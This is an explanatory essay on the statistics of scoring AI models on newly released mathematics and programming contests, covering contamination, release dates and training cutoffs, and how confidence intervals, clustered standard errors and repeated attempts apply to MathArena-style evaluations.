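# The statistical limits of evaluating AI models on newly released competition problems

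## How models are tested on new competition problems

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. In mathematics and programming, many of the questions come from contests for school and university students. Contest problems are hard, their answers are easy to check, and a model's score can be compared with those of human contestants. However, problems and solutions spread across the internet soon after a contest, and language models learn from text collected there. A model that gets an old problem right may have worked it out, or it may have seen the solution in training. Researchers use the term "contamination" for such exposure.

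One remedy is to test a model on contest problems that first appear after its training cutoff, the date after which no data entered its training. These problems are fresh for the model, so it cannot have memorised their answers from that contest. An exam that is fresh for one model may not be fresh for another that finished training six months later.

In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) built a public leaderboard on this idea. They compared models' scores on new and older contests and found signs that many models had seen the problems of a popular 2024 exam. They also considered two other remedies. Some benchmarks keep their questions private, but then outsiders cannot check the results, the owners can give access to some companies and not others, and good questions are expensive. One such benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, needed a $500,000 prize pool to attract them.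 Other researchers change the numbers or wording of old problems, but the same reasoning tends to solve the altered problem, so a model that has seen the original keeps some of its advantage. Contest organisers already write new problems every year and check them for originality, but the exams are short and evaluators do not control their difficulty.

### The contests

MathArena is a project of researchers at ETH Zurich and INSAIT, an institute in Sofia. The first version of their paper, from May 2025, covered 149 problems, of which 143 required a final answer, usually a number or a formula, and six required a proof. The later conference version covered 162 problems from seven competitions. For that version, Balunovic and colleagues replaced one university tournament with another and added the International Mathematical Olympiad and a set of coding problems.

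| Contest | Problems | What the contestant hands in |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (American Invitational Mathematics Examination) | 30, in two papers of 15 | a whole number from 0 to 999 |
| HMMT February (Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament) | 30 | a final answer |
| BRUMO (Brown University Math Olympiad) | 30 | a final answer |
| SMT (Stanford Math Tournament) | 53 | a final answer |
| CMIMC (Carnegie Mellon Informatics and Mathematics Competition) | 40 | a final answer |
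| Project Euler (an online collection that keeps growing) | the 20 most recent | a final answer, usually found by writing code |
| USAMO (United States of America Mathematical Olympiad) | 6 | proofs |
| IMO (International Mathematical Olympiad) | 6 | proofs |
| Putnam (for North American undergraduates) | 12 | proofs |

Programming contests have about as few problems as the proof contests. The International Olympiad in Informatics sets six tasks over two days, and the world finals of the ICPC, a team contest for universities, have about a dozen. Contestants submit programs, which the organisers run on test cases the contestants have not seen.

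Models have improved quickly on these competitions. The IMO awards up to 7 points a problem, 42 in all. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 in 2025. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a model from the Chinese company RedNote earned all 42 a year later. MathArena has since replaced its contest benchmarks with questions from research papers. Its 2025 procedure is still a good one to examine in detail, because the researchers published their code, the problems and the models' answers.

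### One evaluation from start to finish

OpenAI released the reasoning model o3-mini at the end of January 2025, days before the first of that year's two AIME exams.

The MathArena researchers first looked for reputable contests that models could still fail. They tried Kangaroo, a popular contest for schoolchildren, but dropped it because existing models already solved nearly all of it. They then chose AIME, copied its thirty problems into a standard template, and checked each by hand for typing errors. They tested only models that were competing for the top score overall, the best score among models whose weights anyone can download, or the best score at their price.

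The researchers then gave the model each problem with a short instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a marked box. They used the developer's recommended settings and did no tuning of their own, since a model tuned on a test will look better on that test than elsewhere.

An attempt is one answer that a model generates to one problem. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model may get a problem right on one attempt and wrong on another. The model's solve rate on a problem is the probability that it answers correctly in one attempt. This rate can't be observed directly. MathArena collected four attempts per problem, or 120 answers for the whole exam, and a model that succeeds on two of its four attempts at a problem might have a true solve rate of 30% or 70%.

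A program graded each answer by reading the contents of the box, converting them into a standard algebraic form and comparing them with the official answer. This is simple for AIME, where every answer is a whole number, and harder for HMMT, where an answer may be a fraction containing a root. The exams are so short that if the program misreads every correct answer to one problem, a model that always solves it loses 3.3 percentage points. The researchers therefore had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge separately whether each answer matched, and they inspected the cases where the program and the judge disagreed. They also checked for suspiciously short outputs. If a model produced many of these, the likely cause was a limit on output length at the company hosting it, and the researchers might run the model again through another company.

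Proofs needed human graders. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) recruited four judges to mark solutions to the 2025 USAMO. The judges had all been on national IMO teams or reached the last stage of selection for one. They practised on three problems from the previous year, then marked the solutions without knowing which model had written them, except for two models that were added late. In MathArena's general procedure, experts write a marking scheme that gives points for partial progress, and two judges mark each solution independently.

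The score is the average over all attempts, not the best of the four or a majority vote. At its highest reasoning setting, o3-mini got 104 of 120 answers right, which MathArena listed as 86.7%, plus or minus 6.1 percentage points.

The leaderboard also puts a warning sign beside any model released after the contest. The entry for o3-mini on the 2025 AIME needs no warning because the model was released before the contest.

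### Release dates and training cutoffs

In MathArena's early results, from spring 2025, three models scored higher than o3-mini on that exam: OpenAI's o4-mini and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three came out in March or April 2025, after the February exam, so the warning applies to all of them. An outsider can be certain that a model was not trained on a contest's problems only if the model came out before the contest. The same doubt recurs because the strongest models are usually the newest and each contest is held only once a year. In the conference version, all twelve models in MathArena's table of best results had come out after that year's AIME and HMMT.

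There is a small risk that even an older model has been trained on the new problems, because a company that serves its model over the internet could in principle update it between the contest and the test. Balunovic and colleagues ran their tests within hours or days of the contest, which they consider far too short a time for new problems to be used in training.

A warning based on the release date is stricter than the definition of a fresh problem requires, because developers finish collecting data well before they release a model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page lists a training cutoff of January 2026 and a release date of 9 June 2026. The AIME, HMMT, USAMO and BRUMO all fall between February and April. If the stated cutoff is right, their 2026 problems were fresh for Fable 5, but MathArena's rule would still have put a warning beside all its scores on them.

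A model's release date is a better reference point than its training cutoff, partly because anyone can look up the release date, whereas outsiders have to take the developer's word for the cutoff. Contamination can also occur without any exam problems entering the training data. A developer who has several candidate versions of a model in May can try them all on the February exams and release the one that does best, which makes its score on those exams too high.

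The word "cutoff" can also mislead, because it can refer to two different dates. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive and dependable. Both are June 2026 for Fable 5.1, but they can be months apart. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable knowledge cutoff is February 2025, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of its training data. Someone who used the February date would count the USAMO of March 2025 and the BRUMO of April 2025 as fresh for Haiku 4.5, even though its training data extends months past both.

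Problems also stop being fresh when newer models replace old ones. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a data cutoff of June 2026 for all four of the company's current models, including Fable 5.2, so contests from spring 2026 are not fresh for any of them.

The practical importance of these warnings is less clear. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) compared scores on MathArena's newer question sets from before and after each model's release and found them almost always consistent, which suggests that many warnings are false alarms. But those questions come from recent research papers and change monthly or quarterly. The problem could well be worse for a famous exam whose solutions people discuss widely online.

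### Four things a score can estimate

Even a clean score is an estimate with random error. The standard error is the typical size of that error, or how widely scores would scatter around the true value if somebody could repeat the evaluation many times. A confidence interval is a range built by a method that covers the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. For an average like a contest score, a 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors to each side.

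Both definitions depend on what would change if the test were repeated, which depends on what the score is meant to estimate. A score on the 2025 AIME could estimate the model's success on those exact thirty problems, on similar problems, or on next year's AIME, or it could estimate the model's general mathematical ability.

For example, a hypothetical model might take a paper of thirty problems, with four attempts at each. If it always solves twenty of them, never solves four, and has a 50% solve rate on the remaining six, its true average is 23 out of 30, or 76.7%.

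If the target is success on these exact problems, repeating the test means making new attempts at the same problems. Only the results on the six uncertain problems can change. These problems account for 24 of the 120 attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, so the standard error is 2.0 percentage points. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) gives cases where this is the right target, such as reporting a result on a published benchmark or comparing two models on the same problems. Differences in difficulty between problems add no error here, because a repetition would use the same ones.

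The thirty problems can also be treated as a sample from a large stock of similar ones, with the same mix of easy, uncertain and hopeless problems. Each repetition of the test then draws thirty new problems, which may include two hopeless ones or seven. The squared standard error has two parts. The first is the variance of the solve rates in the stock, 0.129, divided by 30 problems. The second is the average variance of a single attempt, 0.05, divided by 120 attempts. They add up to 0.0047, so the standard error is 6.9 points, more than three times as large as when the problems stay fixed, for the same model and the same 120 answers.

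The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publication *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls the first target "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy". NIST's summary of that work, *New Report*, points out that evaluators often publish a single percentage without making clear which of the two they mean. Many evaluators want to make the broader statement, which requires the wider interval.

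Next year's paper is even harder to predict, because it will be another draw of only thirty problems. Even if the organisers keep exactly the same mix of problems on average, the typical gap between this year's score and the model's true average on next year's paper is 9.5 points. If difficulty also changes from year to year, typically moving the model's average by 5 points, the gap grows to 10.7 points.

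| What the score of about 77% is taken to estimate | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Success on these thirty problems | 2.0 points | ± 4 points |
| Success on problems of this kind | 6.9 points | ± 13 points |
| Success on next year's paper, same mix of problems | 9.5 points | ± 19 points |
| Mathematical ability in general | not computable from the paper | none |

The last row has no number because the thirty problems are not a random sample of mathematics. Adding more AIME problems would not fix that. Evidence from other kinds of test helps, but in 2025 it was mixed at best. Grok 4, a model from xAI, averaged 90.4% on the four final-answer contests in MathArena's conference version, then earned 5 of 42 points for its proofs at the IMO. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged only 79.5% on the same four contests but earned 13.3 points at the IMO. Grok 4 did poorly there partly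 because it often gave an answer with hardly any argument, which loses no points in a final-answer contest but nearly all of them in a proof contest.

Results can also be less informative than they look when observers already know what the model can do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argued that this was true of Google's Deep Think at the 2025 IMO. The system had solved a medium-difficulty problem of the same style that May, so solving more easy and medium problems in July did not by itself show anything more impressive.

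## How much a score on thirty problems can say

In the simplest evaluation, a model gets one attempt at each problem and the evaluator counts the correct answers. A model that solves 27 of 30 problems scores 90%, but a model with a true solve rate of 80% or 95% could also solve 27. The aim here is to work out how wide the range of such rates is.

### The binomial standard error

Suppose a model has an average solve rate p on problems of a certain kind, and a contest contains n of them, picked at random. Each answer scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its average score is p. A right answer is 1 − p above that average and a wrong one is p below it. The variance of each score, which is the average squared distance from p, is therefore p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

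The variances of independent answers add up, so the number of correct answers has variance np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n to get the score divides its variance by n². The square root of the result is the binomial standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a solve rate of 80% and thirty problems, this is √(0.16/30) = 0.073, or 7.3 percentage points.

A model's solve rate can vary from problem to problem. For the hypothetical model in the previous section, the variance between problems was 0.129 and the average variance of a single attempt was 0.05. These add up to 0.179, which equals p(1 − p) for that model's average solve rate of 76.7%. With one attempt per problem, the binomial formula gives a standard error of 7.7 points, which is correct if the thirty problems are a sample from a larger pool. It is too large if the goal is to estimate the solve rate on those thirty problems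 alone, because then only the 0.05 matters and the standard error is 4.1 points.

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side. The table gives that distance in percentage points.

| Problems | Solve rate 50% | Solve rate 80% | Solve rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | ± 40.0 | ± 32.0 | ± 24.0 |
| 12 | ± 28.3 | ± 22.6 | ± 17.0 |
| 30 | ± 17.9 | ± 14.3 | ± 10.7 |
| 60 | ± 12.7 | ± 10.1 | ± 7.6 |
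| 143 | ± 8.2 | ± 6.6 | ± 4.9 |
| 500 | ± 4.4 | ± 3.5 | ± 2.6 |

The IMO has six problems, the Putnam twelve and the AIME thirty, and the first version of MathArena had 143 final-answer problems. The rows for six and twelve apply only if graders mark each problem right or wrong, without partial credit. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of problems, so an evaluator needs four times as many problems to halve it.

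Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, calculates how many cases an evaluator needs for a given precision. The paper is about software that sorts texts into categories, but the same statistics apply to competition problems. Estimating a true rate of 90% to within 5 points takes about 145 cases, and to within 2.5 points about 560. The AIME produces thirty problems a year, so the 5-point target would take nearly five years of exams, and the model would be obsolete by then.

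### Why the usual interval fails near 100%

The formula contains the true solve rate p, which is unknown. Evaluators usually substitute the observed score for p, then add and subtract 1.96 standard errors from that score to get the normal-approximation interval, or Wald interval. This method relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell-shaped normal curve. Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals* encourages evaluators to report this standard error with every score and use it to calculate 95% intervals.

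For 27 correct answers out of 30, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/30) = 5.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 79.3% to 100.7%. A solve rate can't exceed 100%, so the normal approximation used to calculate this interval is inaccurate here.

The impossible upper end results from two problems. One is that the distribution of scores is lopsided. A model with a solve rate of 90% can score at most 10 points too high, but it can score 15 or 20 points too low. An interval that extends equally far in both directions cannot reflect that. With thirty problems, the upper end passes 100% whenever the model gets one, two or three wrong.

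The more serious problem is that the observed score also determines the interval's width, so a lucky score gives an interval that is both too high and too narrow. If the true solve rate is 90% and the model gets 29 right, the estimated standard error shrinks from 5.5 to 3.3 points, and the interval starts at 90.2%, just above the true value. If the model gets all thirty right, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval is a single point at 100%. At this solve rate, the model gets 29 right 14% of the time and 30 right 4% of the time, so a slightly lucky score makes the interval miss the true value in almost one test in five.

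An interval's coverage is the share of tests in which it contains the true value. For thirty problems, one can calculate coverage exactly by adding the probabilities of all the scores whose intervals contain the true solve rate. The table also gives the coverage of two alternatives, the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, which the next part explains.

| True solve rate | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
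|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94.6% | 96.4% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 80.9% | 97.4% | 99.2% |
| 95% | 78.2% | 93.9% | 98.4% |

At a true solve rate of 80%, the normal 95% interval contains the true rate about as often as it should. At 90% and 95%, rates that leading models have reached on many contests, it contains the true rate only about 80% of the time.

Anglin found the same pattern in simulations with samples of 10 to 250. At high success rates and sample sizes below 50, the normal interval's coverage was often under 90% and sometimes 60% or less. Coverage also jumped up and down as the sample size changed, because the number of correct answers is always a whole number. Even at success rates of 50% to 70%, coverage in samples below 50 was often around 92.5%.

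### Three better intervals

In 1927 the statistician Edwin Wilson published a method that removes most of the trouble with one change. For each candidate solve rate, one works out the standard error that a model with that rate would have, and keeps the candidate if the observed score lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. The ends of the interval are the solutions of a quadratic equation. With s for the observed score and z = 1.96, they are:

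(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a score of 27 out of 30, this gives a range of 74.4% to 96.5%. The lower end is much further from the observed 90% than the upper end, because scores vary much more for a model with a solve rate of 74% than for one with a solve rate of 96%.

A shortcut for doing this by hand is to add two imaginary right answers and two imaginary wrong ones, then use the normal formula on the enlarged sample. For 27 out of 30, this gives 29 out of 34 and an interval of 73.4% to 97.2%. Kahouadji (2025), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals*, found that four is the best number of imaginary answers to add for a 95% interval. Anglin prefers this method for its simplicity. But after a perfect score on thirty problems, the interval's upper end is 102%, so the full Wilson formula is better for contests.

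The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. It contains every solve rate under which the observed result would not be too surprising. For example, a model with solve rate p solves all 30 problems with probability p³⁰, which is 21% for a solve rate of 95%, about 4% for 90%, and 2.5% for 88.4%. The method allows 2.5% in each tail, so the interval for a score of 30 out of 30 runs from 88.4% to 100%. The method guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true solve rate, but its intervals are usually a little wider than necessary.

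A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each solve rate seems before the test. The usual choice is a flat prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After c correct and w wrong answers, Bayes' rule gives a Beta(1 + c, 1 + w) distribution, and the interval contains the middle 95% of it. Given the prior and the data, the solve rate has a 95% probability of lying inside this interval, which is called a credible interval. Many people wrongly interpret confidence intervals this way.

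| Method | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 79.3 to 100.7 | 100 to 100 |
| Wilson | 74.4 to 96.5 | 88.6 to 100 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 73.5 to 97.9 | 88.4 to 100 |
| Bayesian, flat prior | 74.2 to 96.4 | 88.8 to 99.9 |

The three alternatives nearly agree. Which one an evaluator picks matters much less than avoiding the normal interval.

### The case against the central limit theorem

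Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) made this argument to AI researchers in *Don’t use the CLT in LLM evals*, where CLT stands for the central limit theorem and LLM evals are tests of large language models. The full title limits the advice to evals with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", and they give a 15-problem AIME exam as one example of a small benchmark.

Measuring coverage requires knowing the true solve rate. The study therefore drew 100 solve rates uniformly at random between 0 and 100%, and for each one simulated 200 tests at each of four lengths (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 tests in all. For every test it calculated normal, Wilson, Clopper–Pearson, Bayesian and bootstrap intervals at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, then counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. In the bootstrap, a computer redraws from the observed results thousands of times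 and records how much the average varies.

The normal and bootstrap intervals fell well short of their stated coverage on short tests. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to theirs at every test length, and the Clopper–Pearson intervals were too wide. All the methods converged as the tests got longer.

Part of the failure comes from tests where the model gets everything right or everything wrong, because the normal interval then has zero width and misses the true solve rate. When solve rates are evenly spread, every score from zero to n is equally likely, so such scores occur in 2 of every n + 1 tests. This alone limits coverage to 50% for three questions, 82% for ten and 94% for thirty, however high the stated confidence level. These limits are averages over all solve rates, and the exact figures above for solve rates of 90% and 95% are considerably worse.

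The same faults appear with real models. Bowyer and colleagues calculated intervals for a 20-question test in which models had to spell out strings using 26 tools, one for each letter. For several models, including GPT-4, the normal interval extended below 0% or above 100%, or had zero width.

They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single score, both of which take a few lines of code. The Bayesian result depends on the prior, which is the main objection to that method, so they also tested it on solve rates clustered around 17%, 50% or 83% instead of spread evenly. The Bayesian intervals became too wide on very small tests, but the effect faded fairly quickly with more questions. This seems acceptable for a contest score, since a somewhat wide interval does less harm than one that is far too narrow.

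Researchers who defend the normal interval mostly have longer tests in mind. Even Bowyer and colleagues accept it for benchmarks with thousands of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, used ordinary standard errors for a very large set of model comparisons and found that they agreed with the bootstrap and the sign test, an older test for paired results. However, the benchmarks in Wang's worked examples have 164 to 500 questions. Agreement with the bootstrap would also be weak evidence that the normal interval works on a short exam, because the two methods fail in the same way. If a model answers all thirty questions correctly, every bootstrap resample also contains thirty correct answers, so both methods give an interval of zero width.

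Later work supports the warning about short tests. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated evaluations with 15 to 100 items, using artificial data and random subsets of real benchmark results. The paper recommends the Wilson interval for a single score when each answer is marked right or wrong, and strongly advises against the bootstrap below 100 items. The accompanying software gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items, which would rule out the IMO and the Putnam. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, also uses Wilson intervals, because the normal interval has zero width when an agent always succeeds or always fails.

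### An interval that passes 100%

Evaluators still publish confidence intervals based on the normal approximation. Dekoninck and colleagues state that they use it for individual benchmarks on MathArena. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 96.5% on the August 2026 edition of ArXivMath, a set of 57 questions from recent research papers. Their 95% interval for this score runs from 91.7% to 101.3%.

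Those figures correspond to 55 correct answers out of 57. The Wilson interval runs from 88.1% to 99.0%, and the Clopper–Pearson interval from 87.9% to 99.6%. The reported interval's lower end is more likely to mislead than its upper end, because readers will recognize that a model can't solve 101.3% of problems. A reader who takes the lower end at face value will think that solve rates of 89% or 90% are ruled out, when the data are compatible with both.

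Cutting the interval off at 100% would hide the problem without fixing it, because the lower end would stay at 91.7%. The researchers could instead report the Wilson interval without rerunning the model.

### Error bars of one standard error

The same result can look twice as precise in one chart as in another because some error bars extend one standard error to each side of the score and others show a 95% interval, which is about twice as long. Under the normal approximation, the shorter bar contains the true value about 68% of the time.

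MathArena's result for o3-mini on the 2025 AIME was 86.7% ± 6.1 points. The 6.1 is the half-width of a 95% interval that counts all 120 attempts as separate trials, an assumption that the next section examines. The corresponding standard error is 3.1 points, so another organisation could have reported the same answers as 86.7% ± 3.1. A reader who compared the two without checking the labels would think the second evaluation was far more precise.

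In the blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo (2026) complains that when AI companies plot error bars at all, they usually show one standard error either side of the score instead of the longer 95% confidence interval, and often leave the bars unlabelled. Readers tend to assume that a bar almost certainly contains the true value, but these bars are only 68% intervals. Arawjo names Google DeepMind as one company that reports plus or minus one standard error. The only example of 95% bars Arawjo had come across was from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, although MathArena also labels its intervals as 95%.

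Doubling error bars labeled "standard error" gives a rough 95% interval. This works well for a benchmark with hundreds of questions and a middling score. For a short contest with a high score, doubling gives the normal interval, which is unreliable in that case. After a perfect score, the bar has zero length, so doubling has no effect. If the chart gives the number of problems and correct answers, a Wilson interval calculated from those numbers is better than the bars.

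### The effect of one grading error

All these intervals reflect chance in which problems appear and how the model answers them, but they assume that the marking is correct. On a thirty-problem exam, marking one correct answer wrong lowers a score of 27 (90%) to 26 (86.7%). The Wilson interval shifts from 74.4–96.5% to 70.3–94.7%, and a reader could not detect the mistake from the new interval.

On a thirty-problem exam, one problem changes the score by 3.3 points, which is about 60% of the standard error at a score of 90%. On a benchmark of 500 questions, one question changes the score by 0.2 points, or 15% of the standard error. A short exam has more random error than a long one, and a single mistake shifts its score more even relative to that error.

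If the answer key is wrong on one problem, every model that solves that problem correctly loses a point. A model that gets all thirty right will score 29 out of 30, or 96.7%, however many times the evaluator repeats the test. A model that makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key gains a point. Typing errors in the problem statement can also lead to correct work being marked wrong, because the model may solve the problem as printed rather than the one intended.

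Errors in reading the answers can affect one model in particular. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never put its final answer in the marked box, however detailed the instructions, so a program that accepted only boxed answers would have failed it on problems it had solved. Dekoninck and colleagues sent a second message asking the model to restate its answer in the right format, and they now do this for every model.

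Careful checking makes such errors rare, but even a low rate matters on a short exam. On MathArena, the grading program and the AI judge gave different grades on fewer than 1% of answers. Since August 2026, the researchers have used only an AI judge to grade ArXivMath, and its grades match the correct ones on 99.65% of past answers. If errors occurred at random at that rate, about one in ten sets of thirty answers would contain at least one.

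Faulty problems are most common among those that no model can solve. When the MathArena researchers built Apex, a collection of the hardest contest problems of 2025, they selected problems that the leading models of the time had failed to solve. At a late stage they had 24 candidates, but they discarded half after a more thorough check of the questions and human solutions showed that those problems were unsolvable as written.

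Errors in the answer key matter more as scores approach 100%. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on the 2026 AIME, about one problem short of a perfect score, and one wrong answer in the key would be enough to explain that gap. If several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key, an evaluator should check the key before concluding that the problem is hard.

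## What repeated attempts add and what they cannot

MathArena runs each model four times on each problem. This gives four times as much evidence as a single run about how well the model does on those exact problems, but very little more about how it would do on other problems of the same kind.

### Splitting the variance

The first section's example gave a standard error of 2.0 points for the same thirty problems and 6.9 points for new ones. Two general formulas lie behind those figures. Let pᵢ be the model's solve rate on problem i, so that a single attempt at it has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and let Var(pᵢ) be the variance of the solve rates between problems. For n problems with k independent attempts at each:

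variance for new problems = [Var(pᵢ) + mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/k] / n

For the same problems, Var(pᵢ) drops out:

variance for the same problems = mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (nk)

As the number of attempts grows, the variance for the same problems falls toward zero, but the variance for new problems never falls below Var(pᵢ)/n. With unlimited attempts, an evaluator would know the model's exact solve rate on each of the thirty problems, but not its solve rates on another thirty, which would be different.

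Suppose a model always solves 24 of the 30 problems, solves 3 half the time and never solves the other 3. Its average solve rate is 85%, the variance of its solve rates across problems is 0.1025, and the average variance of a single attempt is 0.025. The table gives the distance from the score to each end of a 95% interval, in percentage points.

| Attempts per problem | New problems of the same kind | The same thirty problems |
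|---|---|---|
| 1 | ± 12.8 | ± 5.7 |
| 4 | ± 11.8 | ± 2.8 |
| 16 | ± 11.5 | ± 1.4 |
| 64 | ± 11.5 | ± 0.7 |
| unlimited | ± 11.5 | 0 |

Four attempts at each of 30 problems make the interval for new problems only 8% narrower than one attempt at each does. An evaluator could get the same precision from one attempt at each of about 35 problems, which would take about 35 answers instead of 120.

The benefit of repeated attempts depends on how many problems the model solves only some of the time. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculates the benefit when solve rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Compared with one attempt per question, two attempts cut the variance of the average score, as an estimate of performance on new questions, by a third. Four attempts cut it by half, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

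Real models seem to gain less than that. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, with five attempts per problem under each of two prompts. On average, a model's five attempts all passed or all failed on 80% of the problems. Even unlimited attempts would have narrowed the interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that gained most. The study used a low temperature (the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's text), and attempts probably vary more at the higher temperatures that developers recommend for reasoning models.

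### MathArena's 2025 intervals

On the 2025 AIME, OpenAI's o4-mini at its high reasoning setting got 110 of 120 answers right, or 91.67%. Balunovic and colleagues put a 95% interval of ± 4.9 points around this score. This is the normal interval from the previous section. Their paper gives the number of trials as the number of questions, but the published figure only follows from the number of answers:

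1.96 × √(0.9167 × 0.0833/120) = 4.9 points

Like the interval for o3-mini, this interval treats the 120 answers as independent trials. For estimating performance on new problems, that is correct only if o4-mini has the same solve rate on every problem. If it instead always solved some problems and never solved the rest, the second, third and fourth attempts would repeat the result of the first, leaving only 30 independent trials and an interval of ± 9.9 points.

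A little algebra shows that such a pooled interval is wrong for both purposes. Let V stand for Var(pᵢ) and p for the average solve rate. The mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) equals p(1 − p) − V, so the three variances are:

| What the interval covers | Variance |
|---|---|
| The same problems | [p(1 − p) − V] / (nk) |
| Pooled answers | p(1 − p) / (nk) |
| New problems | [p(1 − p) + (k − 1)V] / (nk) |

Whenever solve rates differ between problems and the model gets more than one attempt, the pooled interval is too wide for the same problems and too narrow for new ones. For the model in the worked example, the pooled interval would be ± 6.4 points, but the correct interval is ± 2.8 for the same problems and ± 11.8 for new ones.

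Averages over several contests have the same fault. MathArena listed o3 at 87.56% ± 2.7 across four final-answer contests, which matches the result of combining the four pooled intervals. If o3 solved each problem either on every attempt or on none, the interval would be about ± 5.5.

Replacing the normal approximation, which Bowyer and colleagues advise against on short tests, does not fix this. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a paper on proofs in theoretical computer science, lists MathArena's result for Claude Opus 4.8 on the 2026 AIME as 100%. With four attempts at each of the thirty problems, that would be 120 correct answers out of 120, and the Wilson interval would start at 96.9%. The earlier figure of 88.6%, for thirty out of thirty, is a safer lower bound for accuracy on new problems.

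### Clustered standard errors

The standard remedy is to treat all the attempts at one problem as a group, or cluster. Miller brought this method from the social sciences to AI evaluation, mainly for tests whose questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong, so the answers are not independent. The clustered standard error adds a term for every pair of answers in the same group:

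clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/N²) × sum over pairs of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

SE is the standard error, N is the number of answers, sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores of two different answers in the same group, s̄ is the overall average, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If answers in a group tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

When every problem has the same number of attempts, the evaluator can get the same result more simply by averaging the four attempts at each problem and calculating an ordinary standard error from the thirty averages. Those averages vary both because the problems differ and because attempts at the same problem differ, so the standard error includes both parts of the variance.

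This calculation requires more than the total score, because the result depends on how the wrong answers were spread across problems. If o4-mini's ten misses on the AIME were four on each of two problems and two on a third, the interval would be ± 9.5 points for new problems and ± 1.9 for the same ones. If they were four on one problem, two on each of two others and one on each of two more, the intervals would be ± 7.9 and ± 3.5. These patterns are hypothetical, but MathArena publishes every answer, so anyone can calculate the real intervals.

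Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, where 250 mathematics questions each appear in ten languages, and 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H. The threefold difference came from grouped questions, although the paper on the software library *evalci* (2026) attributes it to repeated attempts. With k attempts per problem, the pooled standard error can be too small by a factor of at most √k, which is 2 for MathArena's four attempts, so a factor of 3 would require at least nine attempts.

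In real results with five attempts per problem, Zhou and colleagues found that the pooled interval was typically 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the same ones. They also simulated data resembling the results of three of their models. In these simulations, pooled 95% intervals contained the true average for new problems only 60% to 72% of the time, but contained the average for the same problems almost every time.

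With a single attempt per problem, evaluators can calculate an interval for a model's score on new problems. They can't tell how much of the variance comes from the attempts, so they can't calculate an interval for its score on the same problems. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three attempts per problem are enough to estimate roughly how much variance comes from the attempts and how much from the problems. They consider this estimate a better reason to repeat an evaluation than the small gain in precision.

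They also calculated the best number of attempts for an evaluator who can pay for new problems. On their benchmark, five attempts per problem make sense if a new problem costs about 88 times as much as one answer. Nobody can buy more problems for this year's AIME, so evaluators can get more data only by running more attempts, which soon stop helping.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the randomness. In a true-or-false test with solve rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a model at temperature zero would always give its more likely answer, so every solve rate would become 0 or 100%. The variance between questions would triple, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance of a single attempt would still be 1/4, but averaging over several attempts could no longer reduce it.

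### MathArena's repeated-run check

Balunovic and colleagues also tested whether four attempts are enough. They collected 100 answers to every problem from o4-mini at medium effort and from each of three open-weight models. They divided the answers to each problem into 25 sets of four, calculated 25 scores for each model, and plotted the distribution of those scores on HMMT. The distributions were narrow, which they took as support for averaging over four attempts.

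Their check followed the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) on a small Microsoft model. That report found that accuracy on the 2025 AIME varied widely between runs for every model tested, and warned that two sets of five runs could give quite different results.

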